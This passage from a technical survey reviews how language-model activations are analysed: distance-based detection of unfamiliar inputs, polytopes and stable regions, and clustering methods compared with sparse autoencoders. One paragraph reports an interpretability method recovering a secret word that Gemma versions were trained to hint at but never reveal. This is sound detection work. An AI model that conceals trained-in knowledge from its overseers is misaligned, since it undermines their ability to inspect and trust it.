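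| Mahalanobis distance | 88.1 | 66.9 | 80.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations scaled to equal length | 90.8 | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| The same, plus variance across classes | 91.1 | 83.8 | 88.6 |

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance is worse than confidence on all three datasets, but it is better on all three when every activation is first scaled to the same length. Kim and Yoon credit this improvement to Müller and Hein.

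Kim and Yoon's own addition is the variance of an input's squared distances to all the class centroids. If training has fully collapsed C classes onto evenly spaced centroids, a familiar input has a squared distance of zero to one centroid and K² to each of the others. The variance is then (C − 1)K⁴/C², compared with zero for an activation equally far from every centroid. The variance alone was a poor score, at 59.9% on ImageNet, but adding it with a small weight improved the Mahalanobis score.

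The advantage of distance over confidence depends on how unusual the images are. On ImageNet, nearest-neighbour distance beat confidence 92.4% to 82.6% for pictures of textures, but lost 66.3% to 70.8% on a difficult set of classes similar to the training ones. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, even the best score accepted 45% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 66% for confidence. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) adds that both kinds of detector get worse when the training images all come from one narrow domain, such as medical scans or industrial inspection.

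Researchers have applied the same distances to language models. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a score equal to the Mahalanobis distance between a centroid and the average of the hidden activations over a generated answer. A related score combines this distance with the model's uncertainty about its words by ranking the answers on each measure and averaging the two ranks.

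Finding the right data for the centroids is difficult. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the pretraining data are enormous and usually not public, so one has to compute the centroids from a separate set of prompts. A large distance then shows that an answer is unlike those prompts, but the answer may still resemble something else the model has learned.

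### Unfamiliar inputs inside a known cluster

Distance fails when an unfamiliar input lands among familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), then gave it pictures of dogs. Many dogs landed in the cat cluster, and Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as less familiar than a training-class image only 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

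This follows from what the network had to learn. Dogs also have properties that distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks, such as fur or legs. Training did not reward the network for representing what distinguishes a cat from a dog. If a dog and a cat produce the same activation, neither distance from a cluster nor confidence can separate them.

To estimate how common such overlap is, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on images from the internet, this classifier ranked more than 5% of pairs wrongly when the unfamiliar images resembled ImageNet's. This estimate applies only to linear readouts of the last hidden layer, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the error irreducible. In the small text classifier,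 a nonlinear probe easily found the "country" feature that a linear probe had missed.

The activations often contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, but distance gives it too little weight. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose how many principal components to keep, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best components for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so no single choice made in advance would work well for all of them. Describing the familiar clusters more accurately didn't help either. In a ResNet-50, detection improved steadily as Li and colleagues replaced the measured covariance with a cruder one that treated all directions alike.

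Adding distance and confidence scores worked better than using either alone on some networks and datasets, but had no clear advantage on others. Confidence also has the opposite fault of flagging familiar images that are merely ambiguous. An ImageNet photograph showing several objects can have more than one correct label, and confidence-based scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones only about 60% of the time.

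Networks that compress their classes more may be more prone to overlap. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues compared two sets of trained weights for each of 20 image classifiers. They used the effective dimension of each class's activations, and a related measure of how well the layer uses its dimensions, to predict which set would work better on new classes. Their predictions were right 73% of the time, compared with 37% for choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy. These measures can help people choose a network, but not decide whether to trust a particular output.

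One remedy is to constrain the network during training so that different inputs get different activations. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) does this to prevent the overlap, which it calls "feature collapse". In its demonstration, unfamiliar inputs overlapped with familiar ones in an ordinary network but not in the constrained one. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists several ways to impose such a constraint, but reports that closeness to the training activations still isn't enough to show that an answer is correct. Two cats can also differ as much in their pixels as a cat and a dog do, so keeping different images apart doesn't guarantee that dogs end up outside the cat cluster.

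Another option is to train the network with an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

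## Do large language models have separate regions with sharp boundaries?

If an image classifier places a photograph of a dog in the middle of its cat cluster, a small change to the photograph's activation leaves the answer at "cat". Language models may have similar regions of activation space, where the next-token prediction barely changes within a region but changes abruptly across its narrow boundaries. Some researchers have looked for these regions in the polytopes that ReLU units create. Others move an activation from one prompt's position to another's and measure how the output changes.

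### How ReLU units cut up space

For a ReLU unit with two inputs, a straight line in the input plane separates the inputs that turn it on from those that turn it off. The units' lines divide the plane into polytopes, and the logits are linear within each one. In the XOR network the two lines are parallel, so there are three polytopes. If s = x1 + x2, the logit is −5 where s is below 0, 10s − 5 where s is between 0 and 1, and 15 − 10s where s is above 1.

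The pieces meet at the edges, so crossing an edge changes the slope of the output but never makes it jump. The network's answer changes at s = 0.5 and s = 1.5, both inside polytopes.

Each new line adds one region plus one for every line it crosses, so n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, which is 7 for three lines and 466 for thirty. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that depth raises the maximum much faster than width. An early layer can fold the plane so that several parts of it overlap, and each line that a later layer adds then appears in all of those parts. By their formula, thirty units in three layers of ten can create at least 35,000 regions.

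Transformers can have even more polytopes. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) shows that, in an idealized transformer with fewer heads than dimensions, the maximum number grows as the length of the text raised to a power, which is the number of heads per layer times the number of layers. With 12 layers of 12 heads, doubling the length multiplies the maximum by about 2^144. These are upper limits, and trained networks usually have far fewer polytopes, but still too many to examine one at a time.

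### Groups of polytopes as units of meaning

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes that transform their inputs in similar ways. They objected to treating single units as features because many units respond to unrelated things, such as one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. They also doubted that a direction has a fixed meaning. When they increased the length of the activation vector for a photograph of a cougar without changing its direction, the network's answer changed to "cheetah".

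Polytopes can be compared by their "spline codes", strings with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The codes of neighbouring polytopes differ in one digit, so the network usually computes similar functions in them. The Hamming distance between two codes, which is the number of digits in which they differ, is therefore a rough measure of how differently the network treats activations in the two polytopes.

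Black and colleagues clustered activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Most clusters had a recognizable theme, such as a kind of animal, DNA sequences or an emotional state. Clustering the spline codes also gave meaningful groups, even though the codes leave out activation sizes. But any reasonably smooth function gives similar outputs for nearby inputs, so these clusters are weak evidence that polytopes specifically matter.

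Black and colleagues tested a more specific prediction in InceptionV1, that polytope boundaries are denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They measured density by dividing the Hamming distance between two images' codes by the Euclidean distance between their activations. The prediction held in the trained network but not in an untrained one. The difference in density was small but statistically clear, and it grew towards the output.

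They also predicted that lengthening or shortening an activation would change the answer where doing so crossed many boundaries. This was only partly right. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the activation and the origin, but the answer also changed often when they lengthened the activation, where boundaries were sparse.

A more basic problem, which Black and colleagues acknowledged, is that the proposal doesn't break an activation down into parts. A group of polytopes that contains photographs of wet dogs does not separate "wet" from "dog", so it can't show what wet dogs have in common with wet streets. Directions can show this, at least in principle. Black and colleagues extracted directions from the same networks by non-negative matrix factorization, which rewrites activations as sums of a few recurring patterns. Most of these directions had a single meaning, and the researchers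 were unsure whether polytopes were worth the extra complexity.

Most transformers normalize an activation before each layer processes it, which removes most of the information about its length, so the cougar experiment matters less for language models. GPT-2 also uses a smooth function called GELU in place of ReLU, so it has only approximate polytopes, which depend on where one draws the line between "on" and "off".

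### Moving an activation from one prompt to another

Most polytope edges make little difference to the output, so a more direct way to look for sharp boundaries is to change an activation and measure how the output changes. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated early activations of GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping their length fixed. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and they called this flat area an activation plateau. Activations drawn at random, rather than produced by text, had no such plateau.

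Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved activations between the positions of two real prompts:

1. Choose two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in".
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual-stream activation of the last token after the first layer. Call these activations A and B.
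3. Run the first prompt again, but replace A with A + a(B − A) and let the remaining layers continue from there. Do this for 50 values of a between 0 and 1.
4. For each a, measure the distance d(a) between the last layer's new activation and its original one, and plot d(a)/d(1).

If the output changed steadily, the plot would be a straight line. For three pairs of dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the curve stayed nearly flat, jumped, and flattened again. For three pairs of similar prompts, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one in "a cloud of dust", it was close to straight. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in separate *stable regions*, where small changes to the activations barely affect the output, and that similar prompts probably share a region.

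They then tested five OLMo and Qwen2 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The jump was steeper in larger models of both families. It also became steeper during training, starting from an almost straight line in models with random weights. It stopped getting steeper earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one.

Maps of the plane through three activations show the same development. Janiak and colleagues coloured each point red, green or blue according to which of the three original outputs its output most resembled. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. During training, solid patches with narrow borders formed, and a few appeared to split in two.

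### What the curves leave open

The jumps are good evidence of sharp boundaries, but the straight curves are weaker evidence that similar prompts share a region. Almost any smooth function looks straight over a short enough step, and dividing by d(1) hides how far the output moved in total. A small d(1) would be better evidence that the prompts share a region.

It's also unclear how closely the regions relate to meaning. When Janiak and colleagues sorted random pairs by the steepest part of their curves, the pairs with the gentlest curves consistently shared their last token, while the pairs with the steepest curves did not. After only one layer, an activation probably still depends mostly on its own token, so the regions may separate words more than ideas. The pair "mist" and "dust" has a gentle curve even though the words differ, but that pair was chosen by hand. The difference between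 similar and dissimilar prompts was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that these models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

Another complication with the 1,000 unrelated pairs is that step 3 replaces only the last token's activation. At a = 1, the model therefore combines B with the earlier words of the other prompt, a combination that no ordinary text produces.

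The straight path could also distort the curve. If A and B have equal length and are at right angles, the point halfway between them is 29% shorter than either. Once the next layer normalizes the length, the activation's direction turns twice as fast at the middle of the path as at the ends. This would bend the curve slightly, but it can't explain a sharp jump. The random-weight models also had nearly straight curves on the same kind of path.

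Most of the experiments changed the activation after the first layer. After the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Google's Gemma.

They also argued that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. Qwen2's feedforward layers contain gates, which are units whose outputs multiply those of other units. A change in a gate's sign is roughly like a ReLU unit switching on or off. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates had a different sign at the end of the path than at the start, but the output usually jumped only once.

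Janiak and colleagues describe this count as a weak lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries crossed. It does not show where on the path the gates switched. Activations in the last layer barely move along the flat parts of the curve, so most of the switching in that layer probably happened during the jump. The crossed polytopes could therefore be thin slices packed into the boundary, with few inside the regions. Recording each switch in the early layers, where the activation moves more steadily, would better test the regions' size.

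### How layers build up a jump

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the source of the jump in GPT-2 Large. They moved the activation along a curved path, which kept it from becoming unusually short, and found that each successive layer flattened the plateaus and steepened the jump between them. The number of layers between the change and the measurement mattered most, which would explain why the curves were smoother when Janiak and colleagues started from the seventh layer.

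A small effect in each layer can add up quickly. Suppose a point lies a fraction a of the way along the path, and each layer moves it to the fraction 3a² − 2a³. The ends and the midpoint stay where they are, but a point at 0.4 moves to 0.35 after one layer and to 0.03 after five. The slope of the mapping from starting position to final position, measured at the midpoint, rises from 1.5 after one layer to 7.6 after five.

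To find out which parts of the model caused the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the outputs of all the feedforward layers at their averages over the path, and the plateaus disappeared. Fixing the attention outputs instead had little effect. Normalization isn't essential either, because a version of GPT-2 Large without it had almost the same curves.

The feedforward layers were most sensitive to changes in their input at the boundary. Similarly, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that image classifiers stretch space near decision boundaries. Units also switched on or off more often at the boundary, even after accounting for how far the activation moved. This switching is the best link so far between stable regions and the polytope proposal, because it suggests that polytope boundaries cluster where the output changes quickly.

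### Tests on newer models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. One was Gemma-2-9B, so the earlier exception does not apply to the whole Gemma family. They also found plateaus in Gemma when they changed activations at layers 5, 10 and 20 instead of layer 2.

Their main question was why plateaus exist. Many researchers think that language models store more features than a layer has units by representing them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Each active feature then causes faint false readings of others, and the model needs to suppress these without losing the real ones. If models do this, a change along a single feature's direction should leave the plateau sooner than an equally large change split between two features.

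Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by fitting the edge of the plateau to the equation

(x1/s1)^p + (x2/s2)^p = 1,

where x1 and x2 are the sizes of the change along two directions, and s1 and s2 are the sizes at which each change on its own leaves the plateau. If p is 2, splitting a change between the directions brings no advantage. If p is larger, a mixture has to go farther to reach the edge.

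For directions computed as mean differences between contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", the median p in Gemma was 2.30, compared with 2.02 for random directions. The other five models gave similar results for the contrasting prompts. The effect is modest. If both directions have the same limit, p = 2.3 means that an equal mixture must be only about 5% larger than a change along one direction to leave the plateau. The estimated directions may be imperfect, though. In a small network whose true features were known, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the directions were rotated away from those features.

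These results don't establish that superposition causes plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that models may have learned to be generally robust to small changes, or may push unusual activations back towards the surface where ordinary ones lie. When they made preliminary attempts to find features by searching for directions with a high p, they also found directions that did not behave like features.

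Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, give stronger evidence that the regions are separate. They studied the middle layers of Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved activations around circles centred on the origin and measured how fast the activations a few layers later changed in response. When a circle passed through two activations from ordinary text, the later activations changed slowly in a stretch around each of them, called a basin, and quickly in between.

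Pairs of artificial activations with similar overall statistics usually shared one basin. The fast stretch was higher for a random natural pair than for a random artificial pair 94% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model, so the separation is not just a general property of that part of activation space.

Finlayson and colleagues also used the basins to steer Llama from English to Chinese. They added the difference between the languages' mean activations to each activation, scaled so that the result landed at the slowest point of the next basin. On web text, the most likely next token was then Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength tuned on Wikipedia text. Choosing the ideal strength for every activation would have given 82.4%. The improvement over a fixed strength is small, but they chose each strength using speed, without checking which tokens the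 model predicted.

They describe the work as largely exploratory and expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts. These activations may vary along a continuous surface, as those for lists of numbers did when Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean.

### Is the edge of a region a decision boundary?

In the last layer, a language model has decision boundaries in exactly the classifier's sense. Token j has the logit w_j·h + b_j, so the activations for which it comes first form a single convex region with flat sides. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, describe the same regions by distance. The model's top token is the one with the smallest value of

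‖h − w_j/2‖² − (b_j + ‖w_j‖²/4).

Each token has a centre at half its output vector. The model picks the token with the nearest centre, after giving each token a fixed bonus that is larger for tokens with longer vectors.

Ma and Wolfinger extend these regions to earlier layers by labelling each polytope with the token it leads to when the model processes a single token without context. Attention to other tokens can move an activation into a polytope with a different label. For models with smooth units, the polytopes are again only approximate.

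The edge of a stable region depends on how quickly the output changes, not on a tie between tokens. The two kinds of boundary seem to coincide for the dissimilar prompts that Janiak and colleagues tested. The top prediction was "quiet" after "the street was very" and "a" after "the street was in". The difference between the logits of these two tokens followed the same curve as the output distance, flat at both ends with a jump in between. The top prediction has to change somewhere on the path, most likely during the jump.

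The next-token probabilities then change quickly too. Suppose that the logit for "quiet" is 4 higher than the logit for "a" at the start of the path and 4 lower at the end, and that the middle 80% of this change happens within a tenth of the path. Over that tenth, the share of "a" in the two tokens' combined probability rises from 4% to 96%.

A model's output probabilities can also change smoothly across a decision boundary. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) blended the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas" and asked Llama 3 whether the result was red. The probability moved smoothly from "yes" to "no". When they asked for the most common colour instead, the path from "red" to "yellow" passed through a region where "green" was the most likely answer.

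A single basin may also contain several decision regions. When Finlayson and colleagues moved Llama's activations from the English basin to the Chinese one, the top token changed from English to Chinese between the basins. Their plots show other places where the top token changed but the script did not.

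## Does clustering find usable features in large language models?

Finlayson and colleagues found language basins in Llama by comparing languages they had chosen beforehand. To find features that nobody has thought to look for, researchers collect activations from large amounts of ordinary text and break them down with an algorithm that uses no labels. Clustering can do this, as it did for Elman's small network, but most work on language models uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

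### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a small network that learns to reconstruct the activations of a larger, frozen one. As *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, an encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of h. A common version is

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d z + b_d.

The list z is much longer than h, but training keeps most of its entries at zero while making ĥ as close to h as possible. Each column of W_d is a direction in activation space, so the SAE approximates every activation as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers usually call these directions features, even before they have checked whether the model uses them. They interpret a direction by reading the texts that give it the largest coefficients, and they test it by steering the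 model with it.

An SAE can describe an activation as a sum of several features, while hard clustering assigns it to a single cluster. Suppose a model represents ten colours and ten languages, and its activation for "rouge" is a "red" direction plus a "French" direction. An SAE can describe all 100 combinations with 20 directions. Hard clustering needs 100 clusters to separate them, and none of those clusters represents "red" or "French" alone.

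K-means is effectively an SAE that uses one direction per activation, always with a coefficient of 1. An SAE with a very small dictionary also resembles clustering. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses only 5 to 50 directions to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning, and calls this a subspace clustering method. SAEs have the opposite weakness to clusters because they tend to split a feature that needs several dimensions across many separate directions, as *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains.

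### K-means on a million activations

The hierarchical clustering that Elman used is impractical at this scale because it compares every pair of points. 200,000 activations form about 20 billion pairs, and storing their distances at eight bytes each takes 160 gigabytes. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried it on activations from a Qwen model. It took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens, used 229 gigabytes for 200,000, and failed beyond that. K-means clustered 500,000 tokens in about 7 minutes using 17.5 gigabytes.

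Yu and colleagues' method learns cluster centres, an encoder and a decoder together from small batches of data. It needed 9 minutes and 2.5 gigabytes for the same 500,000 tokens. To test the clusters, they removed the direction of an activation's assigned cluster and measured the change in the model's confidence. In Llama 2, on a task about toxic comments, confidence changed by 0.123 with their method, 0.080 with hierarchical clustering and 0.050 with k-means. In RoBERTa, an older model, k-means had the largest effect on two of three tasks.

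A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used k-means to build a tree from the top down:

1. Save the activations after layer 20 for the tokens of 50,000 documents. Subtract the mean activation from each and scale the result to length 1.
2. Run k-means with k = 64 on a random million of them.
3. Split every cluster in two by running k-means with k = 2 on its members. Do this five times, which gives 2,048 clusters.

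Many of the clusters had a clear theme. The first 64 included clusters of adjectives, place names and biomedical terms. A cluster of nouns split into physical things and social or abstract ones, much like a branch of Elman's tree. Three of the smallest clusters contained the word "in", one after a verb, one in medical text and one at the start of a sentence. Other splits made little sense, such as one that put "is", "was" and "are" on both sides.

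A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged how coherent the clusters were. In each trial it received two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters, and had to pick the single-cluster set. It was right about 97% of the time for clusters, compared with 79% for the directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a dictionary size of 65,536.

This comparison strongly favours the clusters. The judge always saw the 20 snippets closest to the centroid or with the largest SAE coefficients. With 64 clusters, each had about 161,000 candidates, so the judge saw the top 0.01%. An SAE direction had only about 39 candidates, so the judge saw roughly half of them, including many weak examples, which are often hard to interpret. Even with 2,048 clusters, the judge saw only the top 0.4%. A fairer test would show the same fraction of candidates for both methods.

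A cluster built around one word also passes the test easily. Twenty snippets that all highlight "in" obviously belong together, whether or not the model has learned anything more general about them.

The experiment also replaced the last token's activation with one in the direction of a cluster's centroid, keeping the original distance from the overall mean. One prompt ended in "import java", which the model normally continues with the name of a Java library. When the replacement pointed toward the centroid of a cluster for "org", the model continued with a library whose name starts with "org". Another prompt broke off after "was". When the replacement pointed toward the centroid for sentence-final full stops, the model started a new sentence.

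Two examples are too few to show how often this works. Replacing the whole activation is also a weak test, since transplanting the activation of any single "org" token might have the same effect. The examples do show that averaging many activations can produce one that later layers still process like a normal token's activation.

### How much of an activation does a centroid capture?

K-means also does fairly well at reconstructing activations, the task SAEs are trained on. In a test on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 units per layer, replacing every activation with its cluster's centroid preserved 72 to 87% of the variance. Basic SAEs with the same dictionary sizes, about 4,000 and 16,000, had comparable results. Better SAEs often exceeded 90%, but they combined many directions for each activation.

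Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that activations are sums of sparse features, because k-means, which doesn't sum features, reconstructs activations almost as well as methods that do. It is also weak evidence for clusters. It does rule out a round Gaussian cloud, since in 512 dimensions 16,384 centroids could explain less than 4% of the variance of new points from such a cloud. But if a few directions hold most of the variance, centroids spaced along them would explain much of it even with no gaps between groups. Running k-means on a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the activations would help test this.

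The missing 13 to 28% may also matter to the model, as small differences did in Bullinaria's network.

### Letting the data set the number of regions

K-means needs the number of clusters in advance, and its centroids may be unlike any activation the model produces. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoided both problems with a method that goes through the data only once:

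1. Subtract a common centre from every activation and scale the result to length 1.
2. Choose a percentage p, and set a distance threshold so that about p% of pairs in a sample are closer than the threshold.
3. Compare each new activation with the saved ones, called exemplars. If the nearest exemplar is within the threshold, the activation joins its region. Otherwise, it becomes a new exemplar.
4. Stop when a whole batch, typically 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplar.

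The exemplars stay fixed. When Rumbelow used running averages instead, some regions drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the data. For layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a threshold of p = 1 gave 5,796 regions after 3.6 million tokens. The SAE that Rumbelow used for comparison had been trained on 4 billion tokens.

Rumbelow tested the regions on AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts such as "biographical information about a person". For each concept, Rumbelow used 144 labelled texts to choose one region as a detector. A text's score was the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the region's mean. A random new text with the concept outscored a random new text without it 93.7% of the time. The figure was 91.1% for the best SAE direction, chosen in the same way, and 94.6% for a mean difference fitted to the labelled texts.

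The regions scored 93.7% on this benchmark, but a classifier that only counts words, without using the model, scored 93.1%. Word counts are therefore enough to solve most of the benchmark, and the regions' score does not show that they capture anything beyond vocabulary. The 93.7% is also the best result from ten configurations. With exemplars in place of region means, the same 5,796 regions scored only 83.2%.

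A second test used regions to find a secret word that a model had been trained to hint at but never say. Other researchers had trained 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B this way. Rumbelow looked for regions that contained activations from a trained version but none from the original model on the same transcripts, then listed the vocabulary tokens closest to each region's mean. For 17 of the 21 versions, the secret word was among the four closest tokens for at least one such region. Someone who doesn't know the word would still have to pick the right region. Checking only the two regions that the trained version used most, relative to the original, revealed the word for 13 versions.

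The regions also retain much of the information that probes use. Rumbelow described each text by the fraction of its tokens in each region and trained linear classifiers on these fractions to predict properties such as topic or sentiment. These classifiers reached 90.5% of the accuracy of classifiers trained on the full activations when there were 20,295 regions, and 82% when there were 203.

Editing the model through single regions worked poorly. The RAVEL benchmark tests whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, while preserving the others. With 203 regions, the score for changing the intended attribute was about 0.06 out of 1.

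Rumbelow explains that a region groups activations by their dominant features. One demonstration used short prompts that contained two colours, such as "40 (blue) red". A loose threshold gave three regions, one for each final colour. A tighter threshold gave six, one for each ordered pair. No threshold gave a single region for all the prompts with blue in brackets. As with the 100 combinations of colour and language, finer clusters separate more combinations without isolating the weaker feature.

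The result also depends on which activations arrive first. Rumbelow rebuilt the regions with the data in five different orders and matched them by their means. The 20% of regions that looked most reliable, because they had many members pointing in similar directions, had an average cosine of 0.80 to 0.83 with their counterparts, compared with about 0.6 for the least reliable 20%.

### Regions with their own directions

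A centroid leaves out everything that distinguishes the members of its cluster. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, recovered some of this by giving each region a few directions of its own. They used a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s that nobody, to their knowledge, had applied to language models. It assumes that every activation x arises as

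x = μ_k + W_k z + noise.

Here μ_k is the centroid of region k. The columns of W_k, called loadings, span the directions in which members of the region vary together. The vector z holds an activation's coordinates along them, and the noise is independent for each unit. If Ψ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances, region k is a Gaussian cloud with covariance

C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ.

Let π_k be the fraction of activations that come from region k, and N(x | μ_k, C_k) the Gaussian density at x. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that x belongs to region k is

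π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x | μ_j, C_j).

The most probable region isn't always the one with the nearest centroid. Suppose two equally common regions lie in a plane, A centred on (0, 0) and B on (5, 0). Region A has a variance of 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and region B has a variance of 1 horizontally and 9 vertically. The point (3, 0) is closer to B's centroid, so k-means would assign it to B. But it is one standard deviation from A's centroid and two from B's, so the MFA gives A a probability of 82%.

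If the noise variance is 1 in both directions, the MFA describes the point as A's centroid plus an offset of 2.67 along A's one loading, and treats the remaining 0.33 as noise. With several loadings, only the subspace they span has a definite meaning, because rotating the loadings within it leaves the covariance unchanged and fits the data equally well.

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions per MFA. Each region had ten loadings, and each MFA was trained on 100 million activations. They used k-means to set the starting centroids, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to make the training activations as probable as possible. The largest MFAs contain 352,000 vectors, so they are not smaller than SAEs, though they describe each activation with fewer parts.

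Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others were broad, such as one for film and fiction genres. The centroid of the "National" region promoted words like "Association" and "Museum", while separate loadings promoted words related to sports leagues and government committees. In Gemma, the share of narrow regions grew as the number of regions increased, but in Llama most regions stayed broad even with 32,000. This suggests that Gemma groups activations more by word and Llama more by meaning.

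Broader themes often covered several regions. Shafran and colleagues had a language model compare each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours. For 61% of the regions, at least one neighbour shared its theme, and for 20% all three did. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate regions in a larger neighbourhood of emotions.

The loadings clearly improve reconstruction over k-means, which had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of an MFA with the same number of regions. The largest MFA also had lower error than the SAE in Gemma's layer 18 (4.48 against 4.60) and Llama's layer 8 (0.004 against 0.023), though the SAE was better in the other two layers. These results contradict Shafran and colleagues' statement that SAEs always reconstructed activations better than MFAs.

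They also estimated how much of each reconstruction people could interpret, weighting every part by its length. The MFAs scored 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29, but the two scores come from different procedures. For the offset within an MFA region, annotators checked whether an activation and its nearest neighbours in the region shared a theme that the farthest members lacked. For an SAE direction, a language model checked whether an existing description fitted the token and its context. An inaccurate description would therefore count against an SAE even if the direction was meaningful, so although the gap may be real, we can't tell from these figures how large it is.

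### Finding the part of an activation that matters

A more demanding test is whether a method can find the part of an activation that controls a particular behaviour. Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from the MIB benchmark. One, RAVEL, uses the continent, country and language of cities as attributes. The other uses multiple-choice questions, and the aim is to control which answer position the model selects. For both tasks, a learned mask selected the parts of the decomposition to change.

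The scores are percentages:

| Model and property | PCA | SAE | MFA | Mask over units | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
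| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The last two columns show supervised methods. One learns a mask that selects which individual units to change. The other, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a subspace directly from the effects of interventions. The MFA beat the SAE in all eight rows and the mask in five. It beat DAS only on continents, by a small margin.

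The comparison with SAEs looks fairer in the table than it is. Shafran and colleagues fitted new MFAs, with 25 to 250 regions, to the benchmark's own training data and reported the best settings, instead of using the large MFAs trained on general text. The SAEs were general-purpose ones that other researchers had already trained.

To find out which part of the MFA produced the scores, Shafran and colleagues repeated the test in Gemma with a mask that could select only centroids. The scores for continent, language and country hardly changed, at 86, 64 and 59, but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39. They concluded that the model represents a city's attributes mainly by which region the city's activation is in, and answer position by variation within regions.

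However, a single factor analyser, which has only one region, matched the MFA on the city attributes. So one can find a city's country from its region or from its position in one small subspace, and clusters aren't necessary. For answer position, the single factor analyser scored only about 35% in both models, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that regions are necessary there. But PCA, which also uses one set of directions for the whole layer, scored 77.9% in Gemma and beat the MFA in Llama. The single factor analyser may have scored poorly because it had only as many directions as one region of the MFA.

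### Steering towards a centroid

A centroid is a location, so instead of adding the same vector to every activation, Shafran and colleagues moved each activation part of the way towards the centroid:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ_k.

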